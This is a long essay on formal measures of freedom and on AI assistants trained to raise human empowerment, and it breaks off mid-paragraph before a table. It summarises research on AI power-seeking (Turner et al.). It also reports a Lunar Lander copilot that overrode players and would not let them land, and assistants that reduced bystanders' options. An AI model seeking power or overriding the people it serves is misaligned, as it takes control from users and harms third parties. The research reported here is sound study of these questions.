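Diversity is zero if everyone makes the same choice, and highest if people spread evenly over the options. Independence is 1 if outside factors don't help predict who chooses what, and zero if they predict it perfectly. In his invented example, arts and science students elect a president, and the outside factor is each student's subject. The first election has a diversity of 0.42 and an independence of 0.64, so freedom is 0.27. A year later diversity has fallen to 0.38, but the students vote less along subject lines, so independence rises to 0.83 and freedom to 0.32.

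Gabor doesn't count every factor that predicts people's choices as a restriction. For example, he doesn't think a statistician should complain of a loss of freedom because everyone in England drives on the left. He counts only factors that are avoidable and that the society in question regards as undesirable. Choosing which influences count against a person's freedom therefore also involves a value judgement.

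Four years after the essay, the Gabors connected their work to information theory in *The Application of Entropy to the Measurement of Social and Economic Freedom* (Gabor and Gabor, reprinted in 1979), drawing on the work of Shannon and the mathematician Norbert Wiener. They remarked that people often call unpredictability liberty, and entropy measures unpredictability.

Suppes measures freedom solely by the entropy of the shares of people choosing each option. If people spread evenly over *n* options, the result is log₂ *n*, the same as the empowerment of someone who can reliably choose any of them. Applied to the popular vote, this measure ranks the American presidential elections of 1860 and 1912 as the freest, with 1.87 bits each, and Lyndon Johnson's 1964 landslide as the least free, with 0.98 bits. Four candidates won substantial shares in 1860, but women and enslaved people could not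 vote, and the entropy of the votes does not reflect their exclusion.

Suppes also considers the objection that a landslide may follow a perfectly free campaign. He replies that a study of the campaign would usually agree with the result, and that good data on results are much easier to find. This is a reasonable argument for using entropy as a rough indicator, but it implies that the freedom itself is something other than entropy.

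For markets, he measures how uncertain a buyer's next purchase is given the last one. The uncertainty was 1.84 bits per purchase for American car buyers choosing among three domestic makers and all foreign ones, and 1.85 bits for people in an experiment choosing among eight soft drinks. Suppes argues that two markets with the same pattern of uncertainty offer the same freedom, whatever they sell. Sen's objection applies here too, since most people would mind losing their choice of car more than their choice of soft drink.

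### Control people use and control they could have

Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, extends Suppes's measure to situations where people affect one another. He imagines a policymaker choosing between institutions. She knows the rules of each and how people in each role are likely to behave, but she doesn't know what they want. He sets out six axioms for her preferences:

1. She can compare any two institutions, and her comparisons are consistent.
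2. Small changes in how she expects people to behave don't cause jumps in her ranking.
3. If two institutions connect what people do to what happens to them with the same probabilities, she ranks them equally. Actions that nobody would take make no difference.
4. Where chance decides everything, she follows the ordinary rules of expected utility.
5. How much she minds chance taking over one choice doesn't depend on whether people control their other choices. If she learns that genes settle who dislikes bitter vegetables, what she thinks about this can't depend on whether genes also settle who smokes.
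6. Improving one part of an institution improves the whole, provided that the outcomes in that part don't also occur elsewhere.

The proviso in the last axiom protects real choices. Suppose a bus passenger can choose to sit or stand, and the policymaker thinks the two are equally good. If the policymaker replaces sitting with standing, she has swapped one outcome for another that is just as good, but the passenger no longer has a real choice because both options are now standing.

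Rommeswinkel proves that, if there are enough outcomes that matter, a policymaker who satisfies these axioms must score each person's situation as

*U = expected value of the outcome + d × I(strategy; outcome)*

and add up the scores. A strategy is a person's plan for what to do in each situation that might arise. The values in the first term are the policymaker's own, and *d* is a number that sets how much she cares about people's control over what happens to them. The axioms don't require *d* to be positive.

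This makes the defence of counting precise. Three dreadful options and three excellent ones can have the same mutual information, the second term, and differ only in the first. A policymaker who also accepts Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom has to value all outcomes equally, so she can rank institutions only by the second term. When people fully control their outcomes, that term is Suppes's entropy. If they also choose every available option equally often, it is the logarithm of the number of options.

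The policymaker still has to decide which outcomes to tell apart, and Rommeswinkel uses a model of income tax to show that this choice can change which tax is best for freedom, even when the people and the formula stay the same. People in the model differ in their tastes and in how productive they are, and they are freer the more their tastes, rather than luck, determine what they get. If the policymaker distinguishes outcomes only by how much people consume, a flat tax is best for freedom. If she distinguishes them only by how much people work, a progressive tax can be better, particularly when luck affects individuals more than the whole economy. If she looks at both together, how progressive the tax is makes no difference to freedom.

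Empowerment uses the *maximum* mutual information, while Rommeswinkel's second term uses the mutual information at the behaviour the policymaker expects. For the same actions and outcomes, his figure therefore can't exceed the capacity. It is closer to what Ji and colleagues call effective empowerment.

His main example is the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s, where drivers often told black passengers to give up their seats to white ones. A passenger who refused, as Rosa Parks did in 1955, could expect to be arrested. Suppose that one black passenger in a thousand refuses and is always arrested, while three white passengers in ten give up their seats out of politeness. The mutual information is then 0.01 bits for black passengers and 0.88 bits for white ones. The capacity is 1 bit for both groups, even though one of the results for black passengers is jail, because each passenger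 has two actions with two certain results.

Rommeswinkel's measure does better here because fear affects what people do. But it detects the fear only through the lack of variety in their behavior, so as long as refusals are rare, black passengers' score goes up if more of them refuse and go to jail. The policymaker has to rely on the first term to reflect that this is bad for them.

Capacity distinguishes the religious woman who fasts from the woman who is starving, even when mutual information does not. If we are sure that the religious woman will fast, the mutual information between her choice and whether she eats is zero, as it is for the starving woman. But the religious woman could eat if she chose to, so her capacity is 1 bit, while the starving woman's is 0. Rommeswinkel would point out that he is measuring the freedom of a role that many people occupy, and some of them will use options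 that others turn down. An assistant that works for one person doesn't see that variety of choices, and may never see her use an option that she would hate to lose.

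## How can a measure of freedom take account of what options are worth?

A measure of freedom can take account of what options are worth only if it uses information about what people want. The simplest method assumes that we know one person's preferences exactly, while other methods allow for several possible sets of preferences.

Suppose an assistant is planning a woman's Saturday. She could go for a hike, go to a concert or watch television, and she is equally likely to wake up energetic or quiet. If she is energetic, the hike is worth 10 to her, television 1 and the concert 0. If she is quiet, the concert is worth 10, television 1 and the hike 0. The assistant decides on Friday which options to keep open, and the woman chooses among them on Saturday, when she knows her mood.

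The counting rule and empowerment both rank the hike and the concert equal to the hike and television, and rank all three options above either pair. But with the hike and the concert, she can always do something she loves, and she would never turn on the television if she had it too. With only the hike and television, she will spend half her Saturdays on something she barely enjoys.

### One known preference

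If the assistant knows that she will wake up energetic, it can rank each set by its best option, as economists usually do. Every set that includes the hike then scores 10, so the assistant loses nothing by cancelling everything else. On this method, freedom matters only as a way of getting the best option, and a set is worth the same as that option alone.

Foster derives this ranking from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu derived the counting rule. He replaces their axiom that all single options offer equal freedom with one that ranks single options by the person's preferences. He also requires that if a set offers at least as much freedom as each of two others, it offers at least as much as those two combined. The counting rule violates this requirement because the two sets combined can have more options than the first set. If we also require that adding options never reduces freedom, and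 that adding the same option to two sets never reverses their ranking, only the best-option ranking satisfies all the axioms.

The ranking assumes that the person makes the choice herself and knows what she prefers. If a mortal enemy chose for her instead, as Foster imagines, she would want the set whose worst option is least bad, and extra options could hurt her but never help her.

Some economists have tried to combine the quality of the best option with the number of options, for example by using the number to break ties. Sen proposed that one set offers at least as much freedom as another if we can pair each option in the second with its own option in the first that is at least as good. For the hiker, a choice between the hike and television would offer more freedom than a choice between the hike and the concert, because she prefers television to the concert. Foster thinks such combinations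 are ad hoc unless someone can explain why options the hiker will certainly turn down should matter.

### Several possible preferences

Foster's explanation is that we often don't know which preferences a person will have when she chooses. He gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who may turn out to prefer either teaching or civil engineering. Having both careers open is worth more to her than having just one open, even though she will pursue only one.

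His measure, effective freedom, compares the best options in two sets under every preference the person might have. One set offers more than another if its best option is never worse and is better under at least one preference. The hike and the concert offer more than the hike and television, because the two pairs are equally good on energetic days and the first is better on quiet days. Television adds nothing to the hike and the concert, but it does add something to the hike alone, because on quiet days she prefers it to hiking.

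This ranking uses only the order of the options in each mood, but it leaves many sets unranked, such as the hike alone and the concert alone. Foster fills the gaps by counting the options that a set can match or beat in every mood. The hike and the concert together score 3, because one of them is always at least as good as television. The hike and television together score only 2, because neither matches the concert on a quiet day.

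This count gives the best-option ranking if we know the person's preferences exactly, and the counting rule if she might have any preferences at all.

The timing of the choice also matters. In a stricter version of Sen's ranking, one option in the first set must be at least as good as every option in the second, whatever the person's preferences turn out to be. Foster thinks this version suits cases where people must choose before they know what they will want. If the woman had to book on Friday, she might cautiously choose television, which is always worth at least 1, while the hike and the concert could each be worth nothing. Adding television to the other two options would then be useful. An assistant that books things in advance puts people in this position more often.

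We still have to decide which preferences to include. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, describes Ann, who is so loyal to her government that she would never criticise it. If we include only preferences that Ann might really have, banning criticism doesn't reduce her freedom. *On Preference and Freedom* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1998) avoids this result by including every preference that a reasonable person might have. A reasonable person might want to criticise the government, so the ban does reduce Ann's freedom.

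Puppe and Xu's *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings* describes a rule that Pattanaik and Xu proposed for comparing two sets of options. An option counts if some reasonable preference ranks it first in its own set, and some reasonable preference would also rank it first if we added it to the other set. The set with more such options offers more freedom. If our two moods are the only reasonable preferences, the set with the hike and the concert beats the set with the hike and television by 2 to 1. But television alone ties with the hike alone, because each is better than the other in one mood and the rule ignores how much better.

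Puppe and Xu's own rule counts only essential options, those whose removal would reduce freedom. They compare two sets by combining them, finding the essential options in the combined set and counting how many of these each original set contains. This also gives 2 to 1 for the hike and the concert.

However, the rule can rank sets of options in a cycle. Suppose different travellers might want any of three buses, a bicycle, a boat or a car, but nobody would take a bus if a car were available. The three buses beat the bicycle and the boat by 3 to 2. The bicycle and the boat beat the car by 2 to 1. The car beats the three buses by 1 to 0, because it makes all of them inessential. An assistant following this rule could replace the buses with the car, the car with the bicycle and the boat, and those two with the buses, and count every step as an improvement.

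### Averaging over preferences

The American economists David Kreps and Kenneth Arrow assigned probabilities to the possible preferences and numbers to how strong they are. A set's score is then the average utility of its best option:

*V(A) = p₁ × max u₁(a) + p₂ × max u₂(a) + …*

Each *u* is a utility function the person might have, *p* is its probability, and each maximum is over the options *a* in the set *A*. Our example gives these scores:

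| Options kept open | Counting rule | Best option, if she is sure to be energetic | Average best utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Television | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hike | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Hike, television | 2 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Hike, concert | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Hike, concert, television | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Averaging ranks every pair of sets, which Arrow thought any usable concept of freedom had to do. It also needs the most information, because we have to say how likely each mood is and how a good hike in one mood compares with a good concert in the other.

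How much an option adds to the score can depend heavily on the probabilities. Adding the concert to the hike raises the score from 5 to 10 when the moods are equally likely. If the assistant is 90 per cent sure that she will be energetic, adding the concert raises the score only from 9 to 10, and if it is certain, the concert adds nothing. An assistant that maximises this score therefore has less reason to keep her options open as it becomes more confident in its predictions, even if that confidence is misplaced.

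AI researchers use the same kind of average. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues define an agent's POWER in a state *s* as

*POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]*

The average is over many possible reward functions *R*, which take the place of preferences. *V(s)* is the most reward under *R* that the agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor *γ* between 0 and 1. We subtract *R(s)* because the agent receives it whatever it does next, and the fraction in front converts a total into a reward per step. Suppose our woman's two utilities are the reward functions, each option is one step away, and she stays for good in whichever one she chooses. POWER is then exactly 10 when her options are the hike and the concert, and 5.5 when they are the hike and television.

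Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power, so they considered broad ranges of reward functions. If the rewards of different end states are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent has a POWER of 1/2 if it can reach one end state, 2/3 if it can reach two, and 3/4 if it can reach three. POWER then ranks situations by the number of end states the agent can reach, as the counting rule does. It reflects what options are worth to a person only if the reward functions reflect her likely preferences.

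Averaging can also give less weight to options that are nearly the same. Sher uses a measure of variety developed by the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, which gives each relevant attribute a value and adds up the values of those that at least one option has. Suppose speed is worth 3, comfort 2 and cheapness 2. A fast, comfortable car and a cheap red bus are together worth 7. Painting half of the buses blue adds nothing to this total, because a blue bus has no relevant attribute that a red bus lacks.

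Nehring and Puppe showed that measuring variety this way is mathematically equivalent to averaging over preferences, as if the traveller will turn out to care about just one attribute, most likely speed. But averaging over her real preferences requires a forecast of what she will want, while measuring variety requires a judgement about which attributes matter to her freedom. Sher proposes a weighted average of the two measures, so that Ann's freedom to criticise the government can count even though she will never use it.

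### Should the measure be neutral?

The philosopher Ian Carter would object that these methods measure the wrong thing. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021) explains that Carter distinguishes specific freedoms, such as freedom of speech, from overall freedom. Some philosophers think only specific freedoms matter. Carter replies that a released prisoner is glad to be free even if she has no particular plans, and that our aims change in ways we can't foresee. He also argues that a liberal state shouldn't decide which freedoms are worth having. Cote compares overall freedom to money, which we can value before we know what we will spend it on.

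Carter measures overall freedom without considering what actions are worth. He compares the number of actions open to a person with the number that others prevent, and gives an action more weight if its foreseeable consequences take up more space and time. If clapping your hands would start an avalanche, being able to clap gives you more freedom than it would on flat ground. This method avoids judging which actions are good, but the size of an action's effects is a poor guide to why anyone would want to perform it. Cote agrees with Carter that the quality of options affects the value of freedom and not its amount, but objects that Carter's measure neglects how diverse the options are.

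Sher doubts Carter's distinction, partly because measures based on preferences don't just add up the values of specific options either. A film adds less to a person's freedom if she already has many others to choose from. In our example, television is worth 1 by itself, but it adds only 0.5 when the hike is already available and nothing when both the hike and the concert are.

In *Neutral freedom and freedom as control*, Sher (2020) later worked out a neutral measure by imagining judges who value flexibility but don't yet favour any outcome over another. Each judge averages the best attainable utility, as Arrow did, but over preferences that treat all outcomes symmetrically. In our example, a neutral judge might consider all six ways of assigning 10, 1 and 0 to the three activities equally likely. Every pair then scores 7 and all three together score 10, so the hike and television again tie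 with the hike and the concert, and adding television to the other two again raises the score.

When people have full control, neutral judges agree that more options mean more freedom, but they can disagree when control is imperfect. Suppose Omar can reliably reach two of three towns. Lena can aim for any of the three, but she gets there only seven times in nine, and ends up in each of the others one time in nine. Two of Sher's neutral judges rank them differently. One expects to want exactly one of the towns, without knowing which, and gives Omar 2/3 and Lena 7/9. The other expects to want to avoid exactly one town, and gives Omar 1 and Lena 8/9. Empowerment ranks Omar higher, with 1 bit to Lena's 0.60, so even someone who wants a neutral measure has to decide whether to accept this ranking.

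Neutrality seems right in some cases, such as voting. There, Sher's neutral judges all agree, and their ranking matches a standard measure of voting power, the probability that a person's vote decides the result. We wouldn't want that measure to depend on how good the person's candidate is. But neutrality also implies that we can swap bliss and suffering in any set of options without changing how much freedom it offers. Sher accepts that choosing to be neutral is a value judgement, and suggests we could be neutral within a category of freedoms while giving different categories different values. A measure could then treat all candidates alike and still value voting more than choosing a washing powder.

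### A paradox about the value of choice

Defenders of counting often say that choice is valuable for its own sake, whatever it leads to. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that it isn't. He sets out five conditions that should hold if it were:

1. If a rational person could prefer either of two options to the other, having both offers better freedom of choice than having only one.
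2. Adding options doesn't improve freedom of choice if every rational person must prefer something already in the set to all of them.
3. Adding options never makes freedom of choice worse.
4. No set with only one option offers better freedom of choice than another such set.
5. If one set is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.

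Suppose you can buy insurance, go without it or get the same insurance free. You could rationally prefer buying to going without, or the reverse, but everyone should prefer free insurance to both. By the second and third conditions, free insurance alone offers exactly as good freedom of choice as all three options together. By the third, all three together offer at least as good freedom of choice as only buying or going without. By the first, that pair offers better freedom of choice than having to buy. By the fifth, then, being given free insurance offers better freedom of choice than being made to buy it. But the fourth condition rules this out, since you have no choice in either case.

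Anyone who thinks choice has intrinsic value has to reject one of the conditions or the example. The counting rule violates the second condition, and the philosopher Thomas Hurka defends this by arguing that having ten options lets you say no to nine of them. Gustafsson imagines an employee whose boss also lets her choose any lower salary. She can now say no to many more things, but it is hard to see what she has gained.

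We could reject the third condition if what matters is having serious decisions to make. The economist Robert Sugden, who proved a similar theorem with Peter Jones in 1982, considers a patient choosing between a painful operation and one with side effects. Adding an operation with neither drawback makes the choice trivial. Gustafsson replies that the new option might be only slightly better than the other two. If losing the serious decision were a great loss, the extra good option would then leave the patient worse off overall, which is implausible.

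Sen seems to reject the fourth condition. He thinks that someone ordered to read Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*, which he would have chosen anyway, is less unfree than someone ordered to read a matinee idol's reminiscences, which he would never have chosen. Gustafsson replies that Sen is describing the freedom to live as one would choose, and that neither reader has any freedom of choice. Puppe and Xu's rule also violates the fifth condition, since its rankings can form a cycle, but Gustafsson thinks "at least as good as" must be transitive, just as "at least as tall as" is.

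Jones and Sugden conclude that "the value of choice" can mean either catering to many reasonable preferences or requiring significant decisions. Gustafsson thinks the paradox returns once we combine the two into an overall value. He rejects the first condition, and with it the claim that choice has intrinsic value.

For an AI objective, the fourth condition seems the easiest to give up. Effective freedom and average best utility both rank being given free insurance above being made to buy it, as we would want an assistant to do, because they measure how useful options are for getting what we want. But if an assistant is certain of someone's preferences, neither measure gives it any reason to let that person choose.

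### Do people value choice for itself?

Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, France, Japan, Turkey and the United States. Participants read about two identical patients who needed minor surgery and four days in hospital. The patients' insurance plans covered different hospitals, each with percentage ratings for staff and comfort. In 15 comparisons, participants said which patient had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which plan was better, all things considered.

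The researchers looked at cases in which a participant thought one plan offered more freedom but its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. If she still preferred the plan with more freedom, they concluded that she valued freedom for itself. Participants did so in 48 per cent of such cases, and 85 per cent of participants did so at least once. About a third preferred the plan with more freedom at least once even when they thought the other plan had a better hospital. The results were similar in all ten countries.

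Most people judged freedom by the number of options. The answers of 68 per cent best fitted rules that give priority to the number of hospitals, and those of only 3 per cent best fitted rules based on the preferences a person might reasonably have. When a plan with two good hospitals added a third, rated 20 per cent for staff and 30 per cent for comfort, 55 per cent said the larger plan offered more freedom. But only 25 per cent thought it was better overall, and 28 per cent thought it was worse.

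Participants agreed less on whether all single options offer equal freedom. When each patient had only one hospital available, and one hospital was clearly better, 55 per cent said the patients were equally free, while 42 per cent said the patient with the better hospital had more freedom.

Quality mattered much more when people judged which plan was better overall. When one plan offered three mediocre hospitals and another offered a single excellent one, 69 per cent said the first gave more freedom, but 73 per cent said the second was better. Most people seem to count options when asked about freedom, and then weigh freedom against quality when asked which plan is better, much as Rommeswinkel's formula adds a term for control to the value of the outcome.

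The survey may overstate how much people value choice. Participants were judging plans for other people, with nothing at stake, and always answered a question about freedom before the overall question. Ferreira and colleagues found that neither careless answers nor uncertainty about the patients' preferences explained the results, but they did not test whether people would give anything up for more choice. In an earlier laboratory experiment by two of the same researchers, people choosing for themselves valued a menu less than its best option alone, perhaps because they feared choosing badly.

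## What have AI assistants built to raise human empowerment done?

Most methods for building AI assistants start from a guess about what the person wants. In an assistance game, for example, the assistant doesn't know the person's reward function and has to infer it from her behaviour while helping her. The guess can be wrong because people make mistakes, so their actions don't always lead towards their goals. People also change their minds or don't know what they want. And the assistant may be choosing from a list of possible goals that leaves out the real one.

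Some researchers think it is safer for an assistant to increase a person's influence over what happens next than to guess their goal, because the person can use that influence for whatever they like and the assistant doesn't risk acting on a wrong guess. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of a robot that controls four doors, A to D. A woman wants to go through C, but a robot that infers goals misreads her movements and opens B. A robot that raises her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she wouldn't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

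If heavy objects block a woman's way down a corridor, a robot could move them or carry her to the other end. If it moves them, she walks there herself and still decides where to go. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) compare a robot that clears the way to a good parent, who helps a child make her own choices instead of deciding what outcome would be best for her.

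A third argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to need the same things to achieve them, such as resources and staying alive. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, conclude that helping someone get these things is the best choice if we know nothing else about her, though they accept that it could be the wrong choice for a particular person.

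### Replacing Asimov's laws

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) applies empowerment to robots that live and work among people. The three laws come from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. They require a robot, in order of priority, to avoid harming people or letting them come to harm, to obey them, and to protect itself. To follow the first law, a robot would have to understand the word "harm", and even lawyers argue about what it covers.

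Salge and Polani wanted to define self-protection, protection of a person, and obedience in terms a robot could calculate. The robot would protect itself by keeping its own empowerment high, and protect a person by keeping hers high. It would be obedient if her actions strongly influenced what it did. They measured influence by channel capacity and tried the idea out in simple simulations.

Under this proposal, the robot would have a main job, and empowerment would help it choose between ways of doing that job. Empowerment would also help in emergencies when the robot can't safely be switched off because it is in the middle of something vital. The proposal wasn't offered as a complete ethics for robots. It gives a neutral measure a modest role, since whoever assigns the main job has already decided what is worth doing.

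### Blocks, doors and a lunar lander

Later researchers gave empowerment a larger role, but usually replaced channel capacity with something easier to calculate. In Du and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated person stood in the centre of a grid with a heavy block on each side of her, and the assistant could move the blocks. The assistant estimated her empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves, counting the different arrangements of person and blocks that resulted, and taking the logarithm of that count.

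For comparison, another assistant inferred her goal from her movements. When it considered two possible goals and one of them was right, she always reached her goal. She succeeded in 50 per cent of trials when it considered every cell in the grid, and in 55 per cent when it considered two goals and neither was right. The assistant sometimes put a block on her goal. She then waited beside the block until time ran out, which gave the assistant no new information.

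With the empowering assistant, she succeeded every time but needed 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 with the assistant that had the correct list of two possible goals. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring goals is better than empowerment only when the list is short and correct. This is good evidence about what to do when we don't know someone's goal, but not about being neutral about the worth of different options. Her goal was a random cell and no cell was bad for her, so the assistant was right to treat them all alike.

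Their second experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could change the player's commands. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow for a copilot that learned while people played, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. The copilot's reward was

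*R = R(task) + c × E*

where *E* is this variance and *c* sets how much it counts. The task reward depended on landing in the right place, although the copilot couldn't see where that was. The assistance was therefore not entirely free of goals.

Twenty people played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one that received only the task reward. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the empowerment bonus and 17 per cent without it. They also said the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They rated their control higher with it, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

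When Du and colleagues made *c*, the weight on empowerment, too large, the copilot overrode the players and hovered. A spacecraft can move in more directions in the air than on the ground, so a copilot with a large enough *c* will never let anyone land. This is about as close as these experiments come to testing neutrality, and the result counts against it. The copilot was useful only because it also had a reward for landing, and because the researchers had tried values of *c* from 0.00001 to 10 on simulated players to find one that worked.

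Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn to help just by watching. They tried three measures of how much choice the other agent, the "leader", has:

1. the number of states it can reach within *n* steps
2. the entropy of its state after *n* steps, given how it usually behaves
3. the entropy of its next action.

If each action has only one possible result, the second measure equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and its later state. In a noisy world, the measure also rises with randomness the leader doesn't control, so a roulette player would score highly.

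In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the assistant stood on a switch that held a door open. The assistant did this when its horizon was long enough. In another, the door was always open, but the apple lay in a dead end. The leader has few possible moves in a dead end, so an assistant with a short horizon sometimes stood in the entrance to keep it out. An assistant with a longer horizon did not. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried Du and colleagues' method with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. Its assistant opened the door only at 3 and left the dead end clear only at 1, so none of the three horizons worked in both tests.

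The dead end is a second case in which neutrality did harm, because the assistant gave no extra weight to the one cell the leader wanted to reach. A longer horizon can fix this, but only someone who knows where the apple is can tell that the first horizon was too short.

In two larger games, assistants maximised the third measure. In the first, a leader and an assistant had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. In the second, three assistants protected a leader from pursuers. The leader did about as well in the first game as it did with an assistant trained on the leader's own reward. It did better in the second, and Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because their assistants got feedback at every step, while those trained on the leader's reward mostly got it when a pursuer caught the leader.

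But the assistants calculated how much choice the leader had from its actual policy, and the leader had already learned to pick apples or run away. Its choice score was low while it waited for help with an apple and high when it could approach several. The measure therefore contained information about what the leader wanted, so these successes don't show that an assistant can do without that information.

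Myers and colleagues went further in this direction. They maximised effective empowerment, a person's actual influence instead of her capacity. At each moment, they take the mutual information between her current action and the state some random number of steps later. They then add up these amounts over time, giving less weight to later ones:

*E = expected value of Σ γᵗ × I(action at time t; later state)*

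A neural network estimates this by learning to match actions with later states. The assistant did better than earlier ones in more complicated versions of the grid with blocks, and the method also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

Myers and colleagues say their objective helps people reach the states they want, rather than all possible states, because the objective depends on what people actually do. The disadvantage, as in the Montgomery bus example, is that the objective doesn't reward the assistant for protecting an option that someone is afraid to use.

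They also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that she tends to choose better actions over worse ones, that every state can be reached, and that her rewards are uniformly distributed, so that no state is more likely than any other to matter to her. This last assumption is neutrality about worth. The theorem shows that empowerment is a good objective if this neutrality is justified, but it doesn't show whether the neutrality is justified.

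### An assistant that completes the obvious

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) moved from games to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Many programmers use assistants, based on large language models, that suggest code while the programmer types. An assistant often suggests a long block of code with one wrong assumption, and the programmer accepts it and then has to find and fix the mistake. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when there was a decision to make.

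Their method, Empower, prepares training examples as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely the rest of the program is, token by token, given only the part before the cut. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

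In symbols, the length of the continuation is the largest *i* for which

*−log₂ p(next i tokens) < η*

With *η* = 0.32, the value used in the simulations, the combined probability of the tokens has to stay above 80 per cent. Suppose the next three tokens have probabilities of 98, 95 and 50 per cent. The first two together have a probability of 93 per cent, but all three have only 47 per cent, so the assistant learns to write two tokens and leave the third to the programmer.

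Typing something we can already predict carries little empowerment, because it tells us almost nothing new about how the program will turn out. The entropy of a person's next token is an upper limit on that token's effective empowerment, and the formula uses a rough estimate of that entropy. The assistant takes over the keystrokes that have little influence, so the person gets to the others sooner. But the method never calculates channel capacity, and an unpredictable token isn't always an important one. The method treats a variable's name and the choice of algorithm as equally important if they are equally hard to predict.

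#### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models as assistants on 4,138 competitive programming problems, each with one attempted solution written by a language model. Some of these solutions may have been wrong. The researchers tested the assistants on 554 new problems, with another language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion, add up to ten tokens of its own, and continue for up to 50 rounds.

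They compared Empower with models trained to write the next 10 or 20 tokens, or a random number up to 30, and with untrained models, with and without a limit on length. These are the results for the assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B, with two different models as the programmer:

| Assistant | Problems solved (Gemma 27B) | Suggestions accepted | Problems solved (Llama 70B) | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
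| Empower | 17.6% | 67.0% | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| Trained on next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% | 9.7% | 16.5% |
| Trained on next 10 tokens | 6.2% | 26.8% | 10.4% | 25.7% |
| Untrained | 6.4% | 38.3% | 17.0% | 29.7% |
| Untrained, limited to 10 tokens | 6.4% | 64.9% | 15.6% | 53.7% |

Programmers solved the most problems with Empower in all six pairings of an assistant with a programmer. One of the programmers, Llama 70B, accepted the untrained model's short suggestions more often than Empower's but solved fewer problems with them, so acceptance rate is a poor measure of how much an assistant helps.

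Ellis and colleagues therefore also used a score that takes effort into account. A wrong program scores 0, and a correct one scores

*0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)*

A programmer who reads 500 suggested tokens and writes 200 of her own to get a correct program would score 0.86. Empower also came first on this score in all six pairings.

Their headline figure is an average improvement of 192 per cent over a model trained on the same programs without the probability threshold. This is close to the result for one pairing in the table, where success rose from 9.7 to 28.2 per cent. In the other five pairings, the improvement over the model trained on the next 20 tokens ranged from 31 to 151 per cent. The smallest lead over the best alternative was 2 percentage points (21.8 against 19.8 per cent), which could easily be chance.

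#### Eighteen real ones

Eighteen people also took part in a double-blind study comparing Empower with the untrained model limited to 20 tokens. Each participant spent 25 minutes on a problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant.

Most participants (78 per cent) said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's, and later deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, compared with 12.9 with the other. Sixty-one per cent thought Empower's suggestions were more relevant, but this result is not statistically significant with so few people.

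Empower also interrupted less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other assistant made 333, averaging 82. The study had no third assistant that simply made fewer and shorter suggestions, so we can't tell how much participants liked having the decisions left to them and how much they just liked being interrupted less. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulations. Ellis and colleagues chose *η* = 4 after a pilot study, which lets the total probability of a suggestion fall to about 6 per cent. Twenty consecutive tokens, each 87 per cent likely, would reach that limit.

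These experiments show that predictability is a useful signal for when an assistant should stop typing. They don't test neutrality about which decisions matter more, because no assistant in them gave some decisions more weight than others. The assistants also relied partly on guesses about what people want, since predicting someone's next line of code involves guessing her intentions, and the assistants were instructed to try to infer what she wanted next.

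Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the approach to agents that automatically take actions the person would predictably have taken. The worth of a choice would then matter more, because we may be 99 per cent sure that someone will agree to a medical procedure and still think she should make the decision herself.

### Harm to bystanders

All these assistants served one person, but an assistant that widens one person's options may narrow someone else's. A manager's scheduling assistant might keep her week flexible by reserving all the meeting rooms. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this with a simulated user, bystander and assistant on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal, which moves to a new cell once reached, and boxes can block their way.

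Yang and colleagues define the harm to the bystander as

*D = J(reference) − J(assistant)*

where *J* is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with less weight on later steps. The reference is an assistant that acts at random. If *D* is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. To estimate empowerment, they simulate each move the bystander could make, let everyone move at random for two more steps, and calculate how much information the first move gives about where the bystander ends up.

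They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach her goal, and they never rewarded either for what happened to the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

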